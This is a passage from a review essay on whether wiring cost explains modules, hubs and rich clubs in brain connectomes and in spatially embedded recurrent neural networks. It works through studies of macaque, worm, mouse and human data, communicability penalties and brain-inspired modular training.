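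Modules depended much more on position. The macaque areas form two clusters in space, and only 14.6% belong to a module that does not match their cluster, compared with 30.8% for the worm. But when saving wire was the only consideration, almost all the worm's links ended up in the head, leaving the body and tail as a thin string without modules. Some pressure for short paths was needed to free links for the rest of the animal.

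The model was worst at predicting long connections. With wire alone it recovered 60.8% of the macaque's pattern of links, but a reconstruction that balanced wire and path length was worse at predicting links between the two clusters than random networks with the same degrees, because it placed too few there. Real networks also have more nodes of very high degree than the rebuilt ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that other requirements must also shape real networks. The missing links matter most to the argument about a connective core, since a core depends on connections between modules.

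### How much more wire brains use than they need

According to an influential theory, a brain's wiring is a compromise between economy and function. Rubinov (2016), in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, traces the theory to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who proposed that nervous systems conserve time, space and material. In the theory's modern form, modules exist because they save wire, while hubs and rich clubs exist because brains need to combine information from different modules, even though hubs require extra wire.

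Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, measured how far nervous systems are from the minimum wiring length. They kept every connection of 95 macaque brain areas and used a computer to swap the areas' positions to shorten the total wiring. The best arrangement saved 32% for the macaque and 48% for 277 neurons of *C. elegans*. Earlier studies had reported that no rearrangement would help, but they had used far fewer components, such as 11 areas of prefrontal cortex or the worm's 11 ganglia (clusters of neurons), which left fewer ways to improve the layout.

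The 32% probably overstates how much wire could be avoided. Swapping a small area with the primary visual cortex, which is more than 20 times as large as some other areas, would displace everything around them. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas whose sizes differed by no more than 5%, the saving fell to 12.5%. That restriction excluded 96% of possible swaps, so the true figure could well be higher than 12.5%. In people too, *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* reports that rearranging regions would save wire in all 280 young adults whose brain networks it examined.

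Kaiser and Hilgetag also did the reverse, keeping the positions and replacing the connections with the shortest possible ones. This removed up to 90% of the wire. Clustering rose from 64% to 77% in the macaque and from 17% to 43% in the worm, but paths between components took significantly more steps. In the real macaque network, more than 10% of connections span over 40 mm, although no two areas are more than 69 mm apart. Removing these long connections saves wire but lengthens paths, as the trade-off theory predicts.

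The further claim that brains are nearly optimal for short paths is less convincing. Kaiser and Hilgetag scored each network's mean path length from 0, the shortest their search could find, to 1, the longest. The real networks came close to 0, but so did networks with random links, which scored 0.011 at the size of the macaque network and 0.021 at the size of the worm's. A network therefore needs no special design to come close to the minimum, only a fair number of long connections.

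### The human rich club and its price

Hubs account for much of the long wiring. *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure*, a review, describes the first study of a rich club in the human brain. The study used diffusion imaging, which traces nerve fibres by the movement of water along them. Of 82 regions, 12 belonged to the club: the superior parietal lobule, precuneus, superior frontal cortex, putamen, hippocampus and thalamus in each hemisphere. The last three lie below the cortex or on its inner edge. Every region in the brain had at least one link to a member of the club.

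According to the review, about 69% of all communication paths involve these regions, which also account for 40% of the total communication cost, a measure that combines the number of traced fibres with their physical length. That is a large share of the cost for a club containing about 15% of the regions. It may still be justified if the brain needs short paths, because the club's share of the paths is much larger than its share of the cost. This reasoning assumes that signals take the shortest route, which the wiring alone does not guarantee, since a signal carries no information about the network's layout.

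The macaque shows a similar pattern. *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex* reports five modules joined by a rich club of 12 to 45 areas, depending on the cutoff, and many of these areas are connector hubs. The connections within the club again account for a disproportionate share of the communication cost for their number. Short paths tend to run from low-degree areas to the club and then back through areas of lower degree to their target. Some members seem specialised for collecting signals and others for distributing them.

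The data and the measure affect how far up the ranking the club extends. In *Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes*, which covers 91 regions, the rich-club coefficient calculated without connection strengths exceeded chance only for thresholds between 36 and 56 incoming connections. Including strengths raised the upper limit to 75. The six regions the study selected as hubs each had at least 71 incoming connections, so only the weighted measure supports a club at that level. Apart from two regions around area 46, these hubs differ from the six that Chen and colleagues identified in the same species.

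Most of these studies cover mainly or only the cortex. In *The global communication pathways of the human brain*, Schulte, Senden and colleagues (2025) divided the whole brain into 718 regions, with 360 in the cortex, 233 in subcortical structures and 125 in the cerebellum. They combined diffusion scans of 32 people into one network and kept 20% of the possible connections. Of the 100 regions with the highest degree, 60 were subcortical, 40 were cortical and none was in the cerebellum. Among these 100 hubs, 93% of all possible links were present, compared with 20% in the network as a whole.

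All nine subcortical structures in the study contributed hubs, and none dominated, not even the thalamus, which is often described as the brain's central relay. To estimate what the hubs do, Schulte and colleagues deleted some of them and calculated how much influence the network's five modules lost over each other. Deleting the 30 leading hubs, about 4% of all regions, halved that influence. Deleting 30 subcortical hubs had the same effect, while deleting 30 cortical hubs reduced it by 24%.

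This result complicates the comparison between trained networks and brains, because a model of cortex alone, such as the bioRNN with its 100 cortical regions, leaves out most of the strongest hubs in Schulte and colleagues' network. If their map is right, a rich club among cortical units reproduces only the smaller part of the human rich club.

There are reasons to treat the map with caution. Diffusion imaging misses some connections, shows others that do not exist, and cannot distinguish direct routes from indirect ones. Schulte and colleagues removed all apparent direct connections between cortex and cerebellum because the two are known to connect through other structures. This was justified, but it lowers the degree of cerebellar regions and may help explain why none of them is a hub. Degree also depends on how finely the map divides each structure.

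Another possible explanation is position. Subcortical structures lie deep in the brain, where many regions are within reach, and Chen and colleagues' reconstructions tended to put hubs at geographical centres. Schulte and colleagues compared their rich club with random networks that preserved each region's degree but not its distance from the others. So, as with the grid of 100 units described earlier, some of the excess could come from central regions having many links and lying near each other. Schulte and colleagues did preserve the distribution of connection lengths when they selected which connections to keep, so the result is not simply an effect of discarding long links.

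### Rules that grow a network

Instead of minimising a total, some researchers add connections one at a time according to a rule. The simplest rule makes a connection less likely as distance grows. Others also favour pairs of regions that are already similar, a preference known as homophily. One common measure of similarity is the number of neighbours two regions share, which leads to the rule

P_ij ∝ m_ij^γ · d_ij^(−η)

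where P_ij is the probability of adding a link between i and j, m_ij is the number of neighbours they have in common, and d_ij is the distance between them. The researcher adjusts γ and η until the grown network resembles the real one. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier model that combined shared neighbours with distance in this way and produced modularity similar to that of human brain activity.

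Linking regions with shared neighbours closes triangles, so clustering comes almost directly from the rule. Hubs can also arise, because a region with many links is likely to share neighbours with many others, which makes further links more likely. But the only information the rule has about particular regions is their positions, and a region can gain its early links by chance. Such a model may therefore reproduce the number of hubs in a brain but put them in the wrong places.

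Rubinov criticises this line of work on similar grounds. Modularity, small-worldness and degree distribution show that a network is complex without locating that complexity, so a model can match all three and still have the wrong anatomy. He adds that the wiring rules are hard to verify, since nobody has observed long-range connections in a brain forming according to the number of shared neighbours. Judged by anatomy, the reconstructions of Chen and colleagues have partial success in the macaque and little in the worm.

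Growth rules can also produce a rich club for reasons unrelated to the final wiring cost. In *Adaptive rewiring evolves brain-like structure in weighted networks*, networks that repeatedly changed their own connections developed clear rich clubs when rewiring was fast and much weaker ones when it was slow. The connections inside the clubs were no stronger than chance would predict, and the study reports a similar contrast in human brain data. The speed of rewiring can therefore affect a network's hubs, which would not show up in a comparison of finished networks.

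### Whether geometry is enough

Some researchers have proposed that the basic principle of brain wiring is that connections weaken with distance, either exponentially or as a power of distance. There is a strong case for a version of this view in which hubs need no separate explanation. If the probability of a link in the 3 × 3 grid is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance, the centre should have about 1.6 times as many links as a corner. This happens because the centre has more close neighbours, even though nothing in the rule rewards short paths.

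Real brains show traces of the same effect. Chen and colleagues found that the degree of a macaque area correlates with the number of areas around it, with a coefficient of up to 0.49; in the worm, the coefficient reaches 0.29. If central regions have the most links and also lie close to one another, a distance rule should link them together as well. The positions of regions and that single rule could then account for modules, hubs and rich clubs.

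Saving wire also seems to predict the brain's modules well. Rubinov built networks for the mouse and the fruit fly in which the strongest connections linked the closest pairs of nodes, and compared their modules with those of the real brains. His measure of agreement is 1 for identical divisions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The networks scored 0.68 for the mouse and 0.62 for the fly. A benchmark model with the real brain's modules built into it scored 0.84 for both, so geometry alone achieved most of the benchmark's score.

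But such networks use far less wire than a brain does. Rubinov generated others that had the brain's actual wiring cost and were otherwise as random as possible. Agreement with the real modules dropped to 0.43 for the mouse and 0.48 for the fly. Knowing how much wire a brain uses evidently does not tell us where the extra wire goes. This is a serious problem for the claim that wiring cost determines modules, although a rule specifying how connections decline at every distance contains more information than a total cost and might do better.

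A correlation of 0.49 is also a limited success. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in degree that local density accounts for, which is about a quarter in the macaque and under a tenth in the worm. Geometry can be a very poor predictor for a particular area. In the macaque data, the primary auditory area has the most central position but almost no connections.

Rubinov's own model preserves the total connection strength inside each module and the total strength of each region's connections, and leaves everything else to chance. Rubinov took the modules and hubs from the data, so the model does not explain them, but it does show that a rich club follows once both are in place. In all four cases, two in the mouse and two in the fly, the density of connections within the model's clubs was between 0.95 and 1.04 times the real value.

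When hubs belong to different modules or to none, much of their connection strength has to go to one another. Each hub has a large total connection strength, but most other regions are already committed to connections within their own modules, and the total strength of those connections is fixed. Rubinov calls the resulting rich club a spandrel, after the triangular spaces that appear beside an arch in a rectangular frame, whether or not the architect wanted them.

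The numbers depend somewhat on how the random networks are generated. In networks from a second method, which met the constraints only on average, one of the mouse's rich clubs was 1.45 times as dense as it really is. By that comparison, the mouse has fewer links between hubs than expected from its modules and hubs. Neither method supports the idea that evolution had to select for a rich club separately. Even if the rich club is a by-product of modules and hubs, its links could still be useful for carrying signals between modules.

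The same problem of interpretation arises in trained networks. If a wiring cost makes a network modular and something else gives some units unusually strong connections, those units may connect to each other without any further cause. Comparing the network with randomised versions that preserve only degree would then show a rich club that looked like a separate effect of training. To rule this out, the null model has to preserve connection strength within modules as well as degrees and distances.

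## Recurrent networks trained at fixed positions in space

Chen and colleagues rebuilt the macaque and worm networks with only two goals, short wire and short paths. The seRNN of Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues is trained to solve a task as well as to keep its wiring short, and its training never directly rewards short paths. Studies published after *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* have varied the penalty, network size, unit type and positions, which together helps separate the effect of wire length from the effects of other factors.

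### One hundred units and a one-step choice

An seRNN has 100 recurrent units, one at each point of an evenly spaced 5 × 5 × 4 grid. Neighbouring units are 1 apart, and units at opposite corners are √41, or about 6.4, apart. The positions never change, so training can reduce wiring only by changing weights. Every unit receives the input directly, and the output layer reads from every unit. These input and output connections have no length and add nothing to the penalty.

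In the one-choice inference task, the input shows a goal in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps. The goal then disappears for 10 steps. For the last 20 steps the input shows two possible moves, and at the end the network must choose the one that leads closer to the goal. If the goal was in the top right corner and the options are right and down, the correct answer is right. Choosing among all four directions at random gives 25% accuracy, and a network that ignores the goal and picks one of the two options should be correct about half the time.

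The network therefore has to store the goal and combine it with the options. In an seRNN, both reach all 100 units, so a compact group of neighbours could in principle do the whole task. In a brain, by contrast, signals from the eyes and ears arrive in different places and have to be combined. The seRNN task is a weak test of whether a wiring cost produces connector hubs, because it doesn't require distant groups of units to communicate.

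### Weight, distance and communicability

The seRNN penalty takes the wiring cost, weight times distance, and multiplies it by a third factor, communicability, written G below because C already stands for clustering. The full penalty is

λ · Σ |w_ij| · d_ij · G_ij, summed over all pairs i, j

Calculating G takes two steps, which Aslan and Nitschke, in *Paying the Price for Reach*, spell out. The strength s_i of a unit is the sum of the absolute weights of its connections. Each weight is first divided by the geometric mean of the strengths at its two ends:

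a_ij = |w_ij| / √( s_i s_j )

The matrix A of these normalised weights then goes into the matrix exponential:

G = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The entry for units i and j in A is the strength of their direct connection. In A² it is the sum over all two-step routes between them, in A³ over all three-step routes, and so on. These powers are divided by 2, 6, 24 and increasingly large numbers, so long routes contribute little to G. G is therefore high for two units that have a strong direct connection, many short indirect routes, or both.

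Three units in one row of the grid can show how the penalties differ. P and Q are 1 apart, Q and R are 3 apart, and P and R are 4 apart. If P–Q and Q–R each have a weight of 0.5 in both directions, and each pair is counted once, the L1 penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the wiring cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Q has a strength of 1, and P and R each have a strength of 0.5, so both connected pairs have a normalised weight of 0.71 and a G of 0.83. The full penalty is then 2 × 0.83 = 1.66.

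| Penalty (λ = 1) | P–Q and Q–R | P–Q, Q–R and P–R |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weight × distance | 2 | 4 |
| Weight × distance × communicability | 1.66 | 2.82 |

Adding a direct connection of weight 0.5 between P and R doubles the wiring cost but raises the full penalty by only about 70%. The new connection increases the strengths of P and R, so each old connection makes up a smaller share of its units' total strength. Its normalised weight falls to 0.5 and G falls to 0.70, of which 0.5 comes from the direct route and 0.20 from detours and longer walks.

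### Communicability as a cost

Accounts of the third factor's purpose differ. Shakiba and colleagues write that the penalty encourages wiring that is economical in space yet efficient for communication. Aslan and Nitschke write that it discourages connections that are long, strong and part of highly communicable pathways. Aslan and Nitschke's description is closer to the formula, because G enters the loss as a penalty and training lowers the loss.

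The two can be partly reconciled because G is multiplied by the weight. If two units have no direct connection, their term in the sum is zero, however easily signals pass between them by other routes. The penalty falls on direct connections between units that could already reach each other, so its main effect is to remove redundant routes.

Six units with six connections of equal weight show the size of this effect. They can form two separate triangles or a single ring, and each unit has two connections either way. G is 0.70 for every connected pair in the triangles and 0.57 in the ring. Leaving distance aside, the penalty is therefore about 20% lower for the ring, which joins all six units, while the triangles leave them in two separate groups. To that extent, a penalty on communicability does favour efficient communication.

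The communicability factor increases the penalty on triangles, which the clustering coefficient measures, so it works against the high clustering that small-worldness requires. A homophily rule that rewards shared neighbours has the opposite effect. The distance factor also favours triangles, because two units that are both close to a third are usually close to each other. High clustering in an seRNN is therefore more likely to come from the distance factor than from the communicability factor.

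In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues explain that the normalisation dampens the influence of aberrant weights. It also reduces the penalty on connections between strong units, such as hubs. If all weights are equal and two units are connected only to each other, G for that pair is 1.18. If each of the two has nine further connections, to nine different units, G for the pair drops to 0.13. If both have their nine connections to the same nine units, G is 0.36, because the shared neighbours create indirect paths between the pair. Of the three cases, the penalty is smallest for a link between two hubs that serve separate groups, which is the kind of link that a connective core needs.

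The 3 × 3 grid from the discussion of saving wire shows how this can affect a whole network. Every link in the chain, the comb and the star has a weight of 1, so each network has a total weight of 8. A fourth network, used for comparison, spreads the same total evenly over all 36 pairs.

| Network | Weight | Weight × distance | Weight × distance × communicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8 | 8 | 5.03 |
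| Comb | 8 | 8 | 4.44 |
| Star | 8 | 9.66 | 4.01 |
| All pairs, same total weight | 8 | 13.08 | 2.67 |

The star's penalty is higher than the chain's when only wire counts, but about 20% lower under the full penalty. This is a problem for using seRNNs as evidence that saving wire produces hubs. If hubs appear in an seRNN, the communicability factor could be responsible, and that factor has no obvious counterpart in a brain's material requirements.

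The last row, where the weight is spread thinly over every pair, has the lowest penalty and no hubs, so the table does not show that the penalty forces hubs. The calculation also holds the total weight fixed, whereas in training the total weight changes and the network must also learn to solve the task.

Normalisation also affects the overall size of the penalty. When 100 units are all equally connected, G is about 0.017 for every pair, so adding the communicability factor makes the penalty nearly 60 times smaller at the same λ. A fair comparison of the penalties therefore needs a separate range of λ for each.

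### How seRNNs differ from L1 networks

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues trained 1,000 seRNNs and 1,000 L1 networks over a range of regularisation strengths and compared the ones that passed 90% accuracy. They concluded that seRNNs solve the task with modular small-world networks. The publicity for the study also mentions hubs.

The article's preprint reports the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group means divided by the typical spread within a group. It was 1.07 for modularity, usually considered a large effect, and 0.59 for small-worldness, a medium one. The groups still overlap a good deal. If both have normal distributions with the same spread, a randomly chosen seRNN would be more modular than a randomly chosen L1 network about 78% of the time and have higher small-worldness about 66% of the time.

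σ was above 1 in both groups. By the usual rule the L1 networks were small worlds as well, without any penalty on length, so what the spatial penalty added was a higher score. Given how easily clustering alone raises σ, even that difference does not show that seRNNs have short paths between distant units.

Leaving out the networks that failed the task is reasonable, since their wiring is little guide to how to solve it, but it complicates the comparison. A strong penalty causes more failures, and the number may differ between the two groups. The remaining networks may therefore differ in sparsity as well as in whether the penalty depended on distance. Matching each seRNN with an L1 network of the same total weight would be a cleaner test of premise 1.

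The study also found that units carrying information about the goal tended to lie near each other in seRNNs. Nothing in L1 training favours this, because swapping the positions of any two units leaves the loss unchanged. In an seRNN, less wire is needed when units that exchange information are close together. The units can't move, but training can give related functions to neighbouring units. This clustering is stronger evidence of brain-like organisation than a high Q, which any network of short connections would have. It shows that position affects function, but not that each module has its own function.

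Many units also had mixed selectivity, meaning that each responded to combinations of the goal and the options instead of to one of them. Neurons in primate cortex often do the same, and Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues describe mixed selectivity as an energetically efficient code.

All these features appeared together only within a limited range of regularisation strengths (λ). The penalty has little effect if λ is too low, and the network cannot learn if λ is too high. The published summary attributes the features shared by brains and seRNNs to basic biological optimisation processes. That may be right, but it requires also assuming that the balance between wiring cost and performance in evolution fell within the corresponding range.

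### Spiking units and low entropy

The result could depend on the single simple task and single kind of unit used. Sheeran and colleagues repeated the comparison with spiking networks, whose units are closer to biological neurons. Each unit accumulates input, leaks some of it away, and sends a brief pulse when the total crosses a threshold. They trained 100 spiking networks of each kind to recognise spoken digits from zero to nine in English and German, 20 classes in all. The networks they analysed got more than 45% right, against 5% by chance.

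Modularity rose during training in seRNNs and L1 networks, with both kinds of unit, and ended higher in the seRNNs. This supports premise 1 more firmly for modules, although both networks had only 100 units. The rise in the L1 networks also confirms that a network can become more modular without a penalty on connection length.

Sheeran and colleagues then measured how concentrated the weights were. They divided each unit's weights by their sum, treated the resulting shares p as probabilities, and calculated the entropy −Σ p log₂ p. Four equal weights give 2 bits, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1.36 bits, and a single nonzero weight gives 0. After training, entropy was lower in seRNNs than in L1 networks. Among seRNNs, the most modular had the lowest entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. They interpret this to mean that an L1 network can become modular in many ways,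 while the spatial penalty allows only a few.

Part of this follows directly from the penalty, which shrinks long connections and so concentrates weight on short ones. Sheeran and colleagues say that space imposes a particular modular structure. In the seRNN they show as an example, however, the correlation between normalised weight and length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, so length accounted for only about 8% (0.28²) of the variation in the finished weights.

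When each factor was used separately, the networks trained with only the distance factor reached the lowest entropy of all. So distance alone is enough to concentrate the weights, and adding communicability undoes some of the effect. We would expect this from the nine-node example, where the communicability factor lowered the penalty for spreading the same total weight over more pairs.

The spatial penalty also changed the networks' dynamics. The eigenvalues of a weight matrix describe how patterns of activity grow, fade or oscillate. As λ increased, the eigenvalues of the seRNNs lost their imaginary parts, which produce oscillation, and spread out along the real axis. Sheeran and colleagues suggest this happens because the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i, so the penalty favours weights that are similar in both directions, and a perfectly symmetric matrix has only real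 eigenvalues. They link the wider spread to a greater variety of timescales.

### Networks of 50, 100 and 200 units

If physical constraints force a certain structure, networks of different sizes should all develop it. Aslan and Nitschke trained networks of 50, 100 and 200 units with the full seRNN penalty. They used values of λ between 0.01 and 0.25 and trained 20 networks for each combination of size and λ. In their task, the network sees one of four seasons, waits, sees one of six food colours and decides whether to eat. Each season has two safe colours, so a network that always refused would be right in 16 of the 24 combinations, a baseline of 67%. Average accuracy never fell below 88%.

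As λ rose, the median connection length fell in networks of every size, although a few long connections remained even under the strongest penalty. Modularity (Q) increased in the networks of 100 and 200 units but only reached about 0.15 to 0.18. In the smallest networks, Q was already about 0.26 under weak penalties, much higher than in the larger networks, and it fell and then rose again as λ increased.

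The penalty cannot explain the high starting value for 50 units, because it was weakest there. A search for the best division finds some modularity in any graph, even a random one, and tends to find more in small graphs. Without randomised networks for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of each value came from training.

σ exceeded 1 at every size and every λ, including the lowest, and generally rose with λ. Aslan and Nitschke identify λ between 0.05 and 0.10 as a "sweet spot" where wiring becomes modular and small-world without much loss of accuracy. This agrees with the limited window in the original study. They add that larger networks need a weaker penalty, which their accuracy figures do little to support, because the differences between sizes were not statistically significant at any λ.

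The same λ also penalizes weights differently in networks of different sizes. In a densely connected network, G shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of units. Going from 50 to 200 units on the grid makes G about four times smaller, while the typical distance grows by only about half. A weight of a given size therefore starts out with less than half the penalty in the larger network. This difference could explain some of the apparent effects of network size.

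In this experiment, the full penalty made wiring shorter at three network sizes and more modular at the two larger ones. We cannot tell which factor in the penalty is responsible, because the experiment included no networks trained with L1 or with distance alone.

### Matching a brain's communicability

A network can also be trained to match a brain's communicability rather than minimise its own. Rovný, Akarca and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks*, placed 246 units at the positions of 246 human brain regions. They kept the penalty on weight times distance and added a second term, the Earth Mover's Distance between the network's communicability values and those from a brain scan of one randomly chosen person. This distance is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution of values into the other.

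The networks that Rovný and colleagues present solved the one-choice task with 100% accuracy, and their communicability distribution moved towards the brain's during training. The communicability term compares only sorted lists of values, so it contains no information about which regions should communicate easily. Rovný and colleagues report that the organisation of the trained weight matrix nevertheless resembles that of the brain's matrix, but they only show the two side by side and don't measure the similarity.

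### Eleven networks with mouse-cortex data

Shakiba and colleagues make the most direct comparison of penalties. They used recordings and electron microscopy from the visual cortex of a mouse to build eleven variants of a recurrent network, most of them analysed at 312 units. The variants differ in three respects. Their units sit either on an artificial grid or at the measured positions of real neurons. Their starting weights are either generic or derived from how strongly the real neurons' activity was correlated. Their training either leaves out communicability, multiplies it into the penalty as in an seRNN, or requires it to match the mouse's distribution as in the work of Rovný and colleagues.

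Each variant was trained 20 times on each of three tasks. Task 1 was one-choice inference. In Task 2 the network had to decide which of two noisy signals was stronger, and in Task 3 it had to respond to one stimulus and withhold its response to another. Chance accuracy is 50% on Tasks 2 and 3. To measure structure, Shakiba and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of the weights and ignored their signs and directions.

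They also measured assortativity, r, which is the correlation between the degrees of the two units at the ends of an edge. A positive r means that units with many connections tend to connect to each other, and a negative r means that they tend to connect to units with few. The five variants with generic starting weights and no matching term bear most directly on premise 1:

| Penalty | Positions | σ | Q | r | Accuracy on Tasks 1, 2, 3 |
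|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only (L1) | none | about 1 | about 0.1 | about 0 | 0.63, 0.50, 0.50 |
| With distance | grid | about 1 | about 0.1 | about 0 | 0.63, 0.50, 0.50 |
| With distance | mouse | about 1 | about 0.1 | about 0 | 0.79, 0.50, 0.50 |
| With distance and communicability | grid | 1.5–2.5 | no separate figure | positive in Tasks 2 and 3 | 0.62, 0.50, 0.50 |
| With distance and communicability | mouse | 1.5–2.5 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.63, 0.81, 0.94 |

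The structural values are approximate, and those for distance alone come from Shakiba and colleagues' description of the weakly constrained variants as a group. On their face, they show that a penalty on length alone did not make these networks modular or small-world, but adding communicability did. A Q of 0.1 is about what a search for modules finds in a random graph of this size and density.

This is a problem for premise 1, which attributes both properties to the cost on length. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because Shakiba and colleagues set λ to 0.3 for every variant. G is about 0.0055 in an evenly connected network of 312 units, so the networks with the communicability factor started training under a penalty more than 100 times smaller than it would have been without the factor. Most of the networks with distance alone never learned the tasks, and neither did the L1 networks.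 The stronger penalty may have pushed their weights close to zero. Keeping the top 10% of a matrix of near-zero weights gives an essentially random graph, with σ close to 1.

Shakiba and colleagues report that the differences between variants held under moderate changes to the settings, but a hundredfold difference is well outside that range. A better experiment would tune λ separately for each penalty until all the networks had similar accuracy and total weight, then compare their structure.

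Two results are harder to dismiss. On Task 1, the networks at mouse positions did better with a penalty on distance alone than with the full penalty, 0.79 against 0.63, and still had a σ near 1. The networks that started from the correlation-based weights and had to match the mouse's communicability were among the best performers, with accuracies of 0.99, 0.88 and 0.95. They had a distance penalty at the full λ of 0.3, so the penalty had not stopped them from learning. Their σ was also near 1, and they were much less modular than the networks with communicability in the penalty.

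Even this does not quite test length alone, because the matching term could have prevented small-world structure. The threshold could also have hidden it. The weights had low entropy, which suggests that the networks relied mainly on a small number of connections, and noise among the top 10% could have obscured a small world among those few.

The grid networks with the full penalty performed at chance on Tasks 2 and 3, yet Shakiba and colleagues count them among the variants with robust small-world structure. Since these networks did not learn those tasks, their wiring can hardly be a solution to them. The penalty and the geometry seem to have produced the small-world structure by themselves here, so finding such structure in a trained network is poor evidence that the computation required it.

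The "real" geometry may also be distorted, because Shakiba and colleagues rescaled each of the three spatial axes separately so that the neurons' positions ran from 0 to 1. If the sampled piece of cortex is much thinner in one direction than in the others, a small step in that direction counts as much as a large step in another, and the distances in the penalty are not proportional to the lengths of real fibres.

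### What assortativity adds

Of the measures in these studies, assortativity (r) comes closest to testing premise 2, that a wiring cost produces hubs that connect to one another. Shakiba and colleagues describe the networks with an r of 0.4 to 0.5 as "hub-rich". If that description were right, the full penalty on realistic positions would have produced something like the interconnected hubs of cortex.

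Geometry alone can produce assortativity this high without any hubs. In the 5 × 5 × 4 grid described earlier, with links only between immediate neighbours, the best-connected units sit together in the middle, and the units at the corners and edges, which have fewer links, also lie next to each other. The grid's assortativity is 0.60, higher than in any of the trained networks. One would therefore expect position alone to produce an r of 0.4 to 0.5 in a network that favours short connections. Testing for an effect beyond position would require a null model that preserves distance, which this analysis did not use.

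Assortativity also averages over every edge in the network, but a rich club may involve only a few units. A network with negative assortativity could still contain a rich club if each hub had a few links to other hubs and many more to ordinary units. Whether high or low, r is therefore weak evidence about whether hubs are interconnected.

Still, all the networks with correlation-based starting weights, including the most accurate in the study, had a negative r. Some of them, which had the full seRNN penalty on mouse positions, were also modular and small-world, with a Q of 0.4 to 0.5 and a σ of 1.5 to 2.5. Shakiba and colleagues suggest that data from real neural activity may push networks towards distributed architectures rather than densely interconnected hub cores.

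It is unclear which property of those starting weights was responsible. Accuracy stayed just as high when Shakiba and colleagues permuted the weights so that they no longer corresponded to the neurons' positions, but it collapsed when they replaced the weights with new values drawn at random from the same distribution. Both procedures keep the overall distribution of weights, so the distribution cannot explain the benefit. The permutation may have relabelled whole neurons and left the pattern of connections among them intact.

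Training with the same penalty, positions and tasks thus produced modular small-world networks from both generic and biological starting weights, but assortativity was positive with the generic weights and negative with the biological ones. The cost on length alone therefore does not determine whether well-connected units in these networks link to each other.

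## Brain-inspired modular training and networks whose neurons can move

The units of an seRNN have fixed positions. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) lets two neurons swap places, and a recent method for spiking networks lets each neuron move freely through space. Neither method includes communicability in its penalty, which makes it easier to see what penalizing connection length does by itself.

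### A bias towards short connections

The idea is more than thirty years old. Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, asked whether some of the modules in an adult brain could develop through learning. They gave a network's units positions in space and biased learning towards short connections. The trained networks tended to divide a task into subtasks, and the parts of recurrent networks came to run independently. Units also responded to small regions of the input and formed something like the maps in sensory cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places.

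One of their tasks was What and Where, which Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000) describe in detail in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*. The network receives an image of an object on a small artificial retina and must output both the object's identity and its location. The standard version has nine objects, nine locations and 18 hidden units between the retina and the outputs. If a hidden unit serves both subtasks, one subtask may need a higher value for a weight than the other does. An earlier study by Rueckl and colleagues avoided this conflict by reserving 14 hidden units for identity and 4 for location, and the network learned much better. Jacobs and Jordan obtained separate groups without specifying them in advance.

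Di Ferdinando and colleagues object that this worked only because Jacobs and Jordan had placed the units by hand in a way that favoured separate modules. For example, if the identity outputs are on the left and the location outputs on the right, a preference for short connections will link the hidden units on each side to the nearer outputs. In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria reports a similar dependence on placement in a later model of growing networks, where modules appeared only after he and Bowers had limited how far a neuron could reach and moved the two groups of outputs far enough apart.

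Bullinaria also found that modules can evolve even when neurons have no positions and connections have no lengths. He simulated the evolution of networks with 72 hidden units, selected them for fast learning, and limited the share of possible connections they could have. With no limit, the hidden units served both halves of the What and Where task. As he lowered the limit to 50%, the number of shared units fell almost to zero and stayed there under tighter limits. For another pair of tasks, modules evolved even with no limit, so the tasks themselves can also produce modules.

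### How BIMT works

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) developed BIMT in *Seeing is Believing* to make neural networks easier to understand. Most of their networks are feedforward, so signals pass from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the outputs without looping back. The order of neurons within a layer of such a network does not affect the task loss or an L1 penalty, so related neurons can end up anywhere in the layer.

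BIMT draws each layer as a horizontal row of evenly spaced neurons and stacks the rows in a plane. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus the gap g between the rows. The total to minimise is

total loss = task loss + λ · ( Σ |w| · d + g · Σ |b| )

where w runs over the connection weights and b over the constant offsets of the neurons. If the rows shrink to zero width, all connections have the same length and the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty.

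The regularisation strength λ changes during training. For simple formulas, Liu, Gan and Tegmark set it to 0.001 for 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. They probably did this so the network would first learn the task, then lose most of its connections, and finally recover some accuracy by adjusting the remaining weights. For handwritten digits, λ instead rises in four stages from 0.001 to 0.3.

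Every 200 steps, the program also looks for neurons to swap. It scores each neuron by adding up the absolute weights of its incoming and outgoing connections, and picks the highest-scoring neurons in each layer (the top 6 for the formulas, the top 30 for several other tasks). For each one, it finds the swap with another neuron in the same layer that would save the most wire, and makes the swap if it saves any. The neurons keep their weights when they move, so the network's output stays the same. Checking every possible order would be impractical, since a layer of 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

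Inputs and outputs can usually swap places too. This partly answers the objection to Jacobs and Jordan, because the researcher no longer decides which outputs are next to each other.

### Why small steps are not enough

Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, can leave a network with long connections it does not need. Suppose a hidden neuron P is at the left end of its row, while its only input and only output are at the right end of theirs. The horizontal distance is 3 and the gap between rows is 1, so each connection has length 4. Both weights are 1, so the wiring cost is 8. Another neuron, R, is at the right end of P's row and has no connections. Moving P's connections to R would reduce the cost to 2.

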